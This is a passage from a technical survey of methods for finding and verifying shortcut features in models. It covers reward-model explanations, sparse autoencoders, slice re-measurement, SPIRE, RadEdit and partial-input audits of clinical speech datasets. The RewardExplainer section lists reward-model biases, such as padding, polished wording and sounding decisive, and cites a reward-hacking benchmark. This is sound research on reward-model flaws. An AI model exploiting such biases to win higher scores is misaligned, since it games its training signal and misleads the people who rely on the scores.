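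These results describe the benchmark's data. *UNMASK* didn't test any reward model on that data, so its claim to have recovered known reward-model biases is too strong. In the Focus part, long answers are more often the rejected ones, so a reward model that favours length would do worse there. The refusal pattern may not be a shortcut, since refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right answer. To find out whether a reward model gives points for the apology itself, someone would have to add or remove the apology and score the answer again.

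### RewardExplainer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, make this kind of edit part of the search. They train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, in short phrases such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". They test each explanation in both directions:

- **Add** the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer. Its score should rise.
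- **Remove** it from the higher-scoring answer. Its score should fall.

For one prompt about why cattle can fly, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct statement in the better answer to the end lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The first edit also made a confused answer clearer, so the statement's position may not explain all of the increase.

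He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests. For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's explanations passed, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method that uses a fixed list of attributes. But any score change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests. A comparison with unrelated edits of the same size would show how much of the 48.4% is meaningful.

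Passing both tests shows that the reward model responds to a behaviour, not that the response is a mistake. To look for biases, He and colleagues therefore keep an explanation only if the reward model also disagreed with the human preference for that pair. From 50 pairs scored by a model called RM-Mistral-7B, they ended up with six candidate biases:

- padding an answer without adding content
- using polished or prestigious language
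- repeating the user's own context
- adding loosely related applications
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

The human preferences add information that the scores lack, but this filter works only where the reward model disagrees with people. If people also preferred padded answers, the reward model would agree with them and the filter would discard the explanation. Error clustering misses a hospital tag that always matches the label for the same reason.

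Retraining gives some evidence that the candidates matter. He and colleagues added the biases to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

### Sparse autoencoders for text

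A sparse autoencoder can propose features that are hard to write as rules. HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a set of texts and a target variable, such as a label. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. Convert each text's embedding into a sparse list of features.
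2. Select the features that best predict the target, for example with LASSO, a regression that sets most weights to zero.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate a feature and texts that don't activate it, and ask it to describe the difference.

The output is a list of hypotheses in plain language. They describe correlations in the data when the target is human labels, and what high-scoring answers have in common when the target is a reward model's scores. The second is closer to the model's behaviour but still doesn't prove that the model relies on those features. For instance, if high-scoring answers are long, many features that merely accompany length will also predict the score. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* addresses this by letting the researcher name variables to control for in step 2, though this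 works only for variables the researcher has thought of.

The hypotheses also need checking, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for following this kind of search with formal statistical tests.

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to compare two language models. For each word in a large body of text, the input combines an embedding of 768 numbers with the probability that each model gave to that word. As in Domino, the embedding would otherwise outweigh the probabilities, so the method scales the probabilities up until they make up 70% of the input's total magnitude. It keeps features whose words one model predicts clearly better than the other. A language model labels each group of words, and Tjuatja and Neubig then correct or discard bad labels.

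The groups can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost the same average performance, yet this comparison produced the most groups. For example, OLMo was better at predicting some uses of commas, and Llama at predicting quotation marks.

To check whether such differences also appear in the models' writing, Tjuatja and Neubig had the 13-billion-parameter versions generate 500 texts each and counted eight strings taken from the groups. The frequencies of six strings differed significantly in the expected direction, and all six differences would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This is evidence that the groups describe how the models differ. The experiment doesn't test for shortcuts, because one model can predict commas better than another without using a shortcut.

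## Checking that a suspected shortcut is real

A tool that searches for errors returns a biased sample of the model's behaviour. Suppose the classifier in Plumb and colleagues' zebra example correctly classifies 180 of 200 photographs of zebras with people. Someone shown only the other 20 would conclude that it always fails on such pictures. On 200 new photographs of the same kind, the classifier would again be right about 90% of the time, and chance would rarely push the result outside 86–94%.

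All 20 errors fit the description "zebras with people", but this shows only that people are common among the errors. It doesn't follow that the model is often wrong on pictures with people.

Gao and colleagues tested Domino's descriptions of a large vision transformer's errors and found that some described images the model usually got right. For example, the model failed on only 10% of new images that matched the description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

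### Measuring the slice again

The remedy has four steps:

1. Define the slice in words or by a rule.
2. Collect new examples that fit the definition, without looking at the model's answers. Leave out any that the tool used.
3. Collect a comparison group in the same way.
4. Measure accuracy on both groups.

The comparison group can change the conclusion. The average failure rates were 7–9% for Domino's usable descriptions, compared with 1.3% for generic descriptions such as "a photo of a broom". The model's failure rate on ImageNet was higher, at 11.5%, but Gao and colleagues counted failures differently there, and the model could be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture. Domino had therefore found somewhat harder images, but the model still got most of them right.

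Collecting new examples can be slow. An engineer who suspects that a toxicity classifier fails on comments about Muslims could search for "muslim" and "islam", but would miss relevant comments that mention only Turkey or Saudi Arabia. SemSlicer, a tool by Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to label the comments. They estimate that labelling 6,000 comments this way costs between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with $432 for crowd workers.

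In a test on 26 slices whose members were already known, SemSlicer identified all seven slices with significantly lower performance and wrongly flagged one other. But putting the wrong examples in a slice can hide much of a failure. In one dataset, a classifier scored 93.5% overall and 82.8% on comments that people had labelled as mentioning homosexuality, but 87.8% on the comments SemSlicer selected for that slice, which made the gap look roughly half as large.

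### How many examples a test needs

To compare a slice with a group of the same size, the number of examples needed in each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01 = 196 examples in each group. Fewer examples are enough if a large test set has already established the 90% figure.

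| True accuracy on the slice | Examples needed if 90% is already known | Examples needed in each group if both are sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 59 |
| 80% | 86 | 196 |
| 85% | 316 | 683 |

Johnson and colleagues checked each hypothesis with 15 to 40 images, which is too few to reliably measure gaps smaller than the 20 points they required. If a slice with a true accuracy of 80% is compared with a known accuracy of 90%, a test with 40 images would detect the difference only about 56% of the time. With 15 images, the slice's measured accuracy would be more than 20 points below 90% about 16% of the time.

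These numbers are calculated for independent examples, so ten radiographs of one patient provide less evidence than ten radiographs of different patients. Anyone who tests many candidates also needs to correct for multiple testing.

### Adding, removing and swapping the feature

A new sample can confirm that the model fails on a slice, but not why. To test for reliance on the hospital tag, we can edit the knee radiographs in three ways:

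| Edit | Model that uses only the tag | Model that uses only the bone |
|---|---|---|
| Add a tag to a healthy knee | Changes to "arthritis" | Stays "healthy" |
| Remove the tag from an arthritic knee | Changes to "healthy" | Stays "arthritis" |
| Move the tag from an arthritic knee to a healthy one | Both answers change | Neither answer changes |

Adding the tag shows whether it can override other evidence, and removing it shows whether the model can answer correctly without it. A model that uses both the tag and the bone may pass one test and fail the other. Recording changes in probability also helps, since a tag can influence an answer without reversing it.

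The swap helps to rule out a side effect of editing. If any edit makes the model more likely to answer "arthritis", the swap will raise the probability of that answer for both images in the pair. If the model relies on the tag, the swap will raise the probability for one image and lower it for the other.

### SPIRE

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, turned removal into a systematic search called SPIRE. They used the photographs in COCO, in which people have outlined the objects. For a model that detects tennis rackets, the test works like this:

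1. Take the images that contain both a racket and a person.
2. Cover the people with grey boxes, but leave the racket visible.
3. Count how often the model changes its answer about the racket.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of objects, and rank the pairs by how often the answer changes.

Hiding the people changed the model's answer for 63% of the images. Among about 2,700 pairs of objects, there were 29 in which hiding one object changed the answer for at least 40% of the images.

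Unedited photographs supported the racket result. The model detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people, but only 41.2% in pictures without them. Alone, this comparison would be weaker evidence because rackets without players might also be smaller or partly hidden. The edits avoid this problem by keeping the racket the same, but they introduce grey boxes. Since the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that the model relies on people.

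The shortcut also caused false alarms. Although the model was 99.5% accurate on images with people but no racket, these images are so common in COCO that they accounted for about 40% of its errors.

SPIRE also showed that correlations in the training data are a poor guide to what a model relies on. People appear in 54% of COCO images and the same share of those with a toothbrush, yet the toothbrush detector relied on people. In a separate experiment, the researchers introduced correlations of different strengths between 13 pairs of objects. For five pairs, even a very strong correlation hardly reduced the model's accuracy on data without that correlation.

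SPIRE can test only features that someone has labelled and knows how to edit, so a search over COCO's object labels would not test the effect of removing a watermark.

### When the edit itself changes the answer

A grey box could change a prediction because it looks strange rather than because it hides a person. But across all the pairs SPIRE tested, covering an object changed a median of only 7.7% of predictions, so grey boxes in general don't explain the 63%. People may take up more space than the average object, so a stricter control would cover an equally large area elsewhere in the same images.

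Traces of editing can also become a new shortcut if developers train on the edited images. If they put grey boxes only over people in pictures with rackets, every image with a box contains a racket. For positive correlations like the one between people and rackets, SPIRE covers rackets as often as people, so the box doesn't predict the label.

An edit can also change more than the tester intended. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in chest X-rays in *RadEdit*. A collapsed lung and the chest drain used to treat it often appear together in training images, so an image generator asked to remove one may remove both. If the classifier labels the edited image healthy, it could be responding to either change, and a tester who doesn't notice the missing drain may overestimate how well the classifier detects a collapsed lung.

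RadEdit uses two masks to prevent this. One marks the area to edit, and the other marks what must stay the same, such as the drain. The generator can make small adjustments elsewhere, which avoids a visible border around the edit. When Pérez-García and colleagues edited the collapsed lung out of the images but kept the drain, a classifier still labelled some of them as diseased because it had learned to detect drains.

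The masks work only if the two features are mostly in different places, and someone has to know about the drain to protect it. As with counterfactual images and *UNMASK*'s rewritten texts, someone who knows the task should also check whether the correct label has changed.

### Removing the signal that the model should need

A *partial-input test* removes the evidence that a model is supposed to use. If the model still does better than guessing, the remaining input contains another clue. For the knee model, we could cover the joint and keep only the edges of the radiograph.

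Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, ran such a test on the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people describe a picture. They extracted the silent parts, joined them and trained a speech model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from them. They did the same with other recordings, including ADReSS and ADReSSo, two cleaned versions of Pitt data.

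| Recordings | Accuracy on full audio | Accuracy on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after reducing noise and equalising volume | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin recordings | 81.0% | 57.3% |

The likely explanation is that background noise differed between patients and healthy people. Cleaning the Mandarin recordings hardly changed the results, which suggests that cleaning doesn't destroy much useful information about speech.

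The baseline for guessing depends on the balance of classes. Liu and colleagues used one recording each from 168 patients and 99 healthy people. If the silent recordings kept that ratio, always answering "Alzheimer's" would score about 63%, so the cleaned Pitt silence may contain no usable clue. ADReSSo has nearly equal classes, and its 61.3% is about three standard errors above guessing.

Success on silence shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model trained on speech uses it. The same was true of the X-ray questions that a text-only model could answer. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a model only on the participants' speech, then testing it on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions. With the Pitt recordings, it identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% with the Mandarin recordings.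 Interviewers may speak differently to patients, but the large difference between the collections suggests that the Pitt model also relied on the recording conditions.

### An audit of five speech datasets

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) extended this test to five clinical speech datasets. They trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on the parts without speech, and on the full audio. The table shows their results with features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class, then averages those scores weighted by class size.

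| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | First second | Silence | Full audio | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
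| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

TORGO is the most suspicious of the diagnostic datasets, since silence worked slightly better than speech. Jouaiti and Ma also cite earlier work that found recording artefacts in it. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, and they kept about 20% (three people) for testing, so the score could change a lot with a different three.

For depression, equal scores on silence and full audio are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they seem. In DAIC-WoZ, 76% of the participants were not depressed, and a classifier that always answers "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66 on data with that balance. The scores of 0.74 are only slightly higher, so the full audio may have contributed little useful information.

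The UCLASS result doesn't involve a diagnosis, because everyone in that dataset stutters. Background noise is legitimate evidence of the recording site. But the result shows that the features contain information about the site, which could become a shortcut if patients and healthy people were recorded in different places.

Partial-input tests can wrongly suggest a shortcut or miss a real one. For example, a disease classifier can score well on the silent parts of speech recordings without using a shortcut, because silence can contain real evidence of disease, such as breathing sounds, or longer pauses if the test preserves their length. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because removing the speech also removes any microphone distortion that is audible only when someone speaks.

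### Three separate verdicts

Someone who reports a shortcut may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails on this slice | Lower accuracy on enough new examples that fit a written definition | A group of errors that share a description |
| The model relies on this feature | A change in output when someone changes only that feature, with controls for the edit | A correlation in the data, a heatmap, or another model's success on partial input |
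| The feature is spurious | A judgement about the task and where people will use the model | Any measurement of the model alone |

A model can fail on a group of images without relying on a shortcut, as when it fails on small cups because they have too few pixels. It can also rely on a shortcut that causes no test errors, such as a hospital tag that matches the label in every test image.

The third claim can be hard to settle even when the experiment is clear. Plumb and colleagues also used SPIRE on a model that distinguishes runways from streets. Hiding the aeroplanes in pictures of runways changed the model's answer 50.7% of the time, so it clearly relied on them. An aeroplane is good evidence of a runway for someone sorting holiday photographs, but relying on aeroplanes is a serious fault in a system that has to recognise empty runways.

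Plumb and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether a pattern is spurious, and note that a repair may not be worth making if conditions are certain to stay the same. Retraining raised the model's average precision from 48.9% to 83.2% on data where aeroplanes no longer predicted the answer, but lowered it from 95.0% to 92.8% on the original data.
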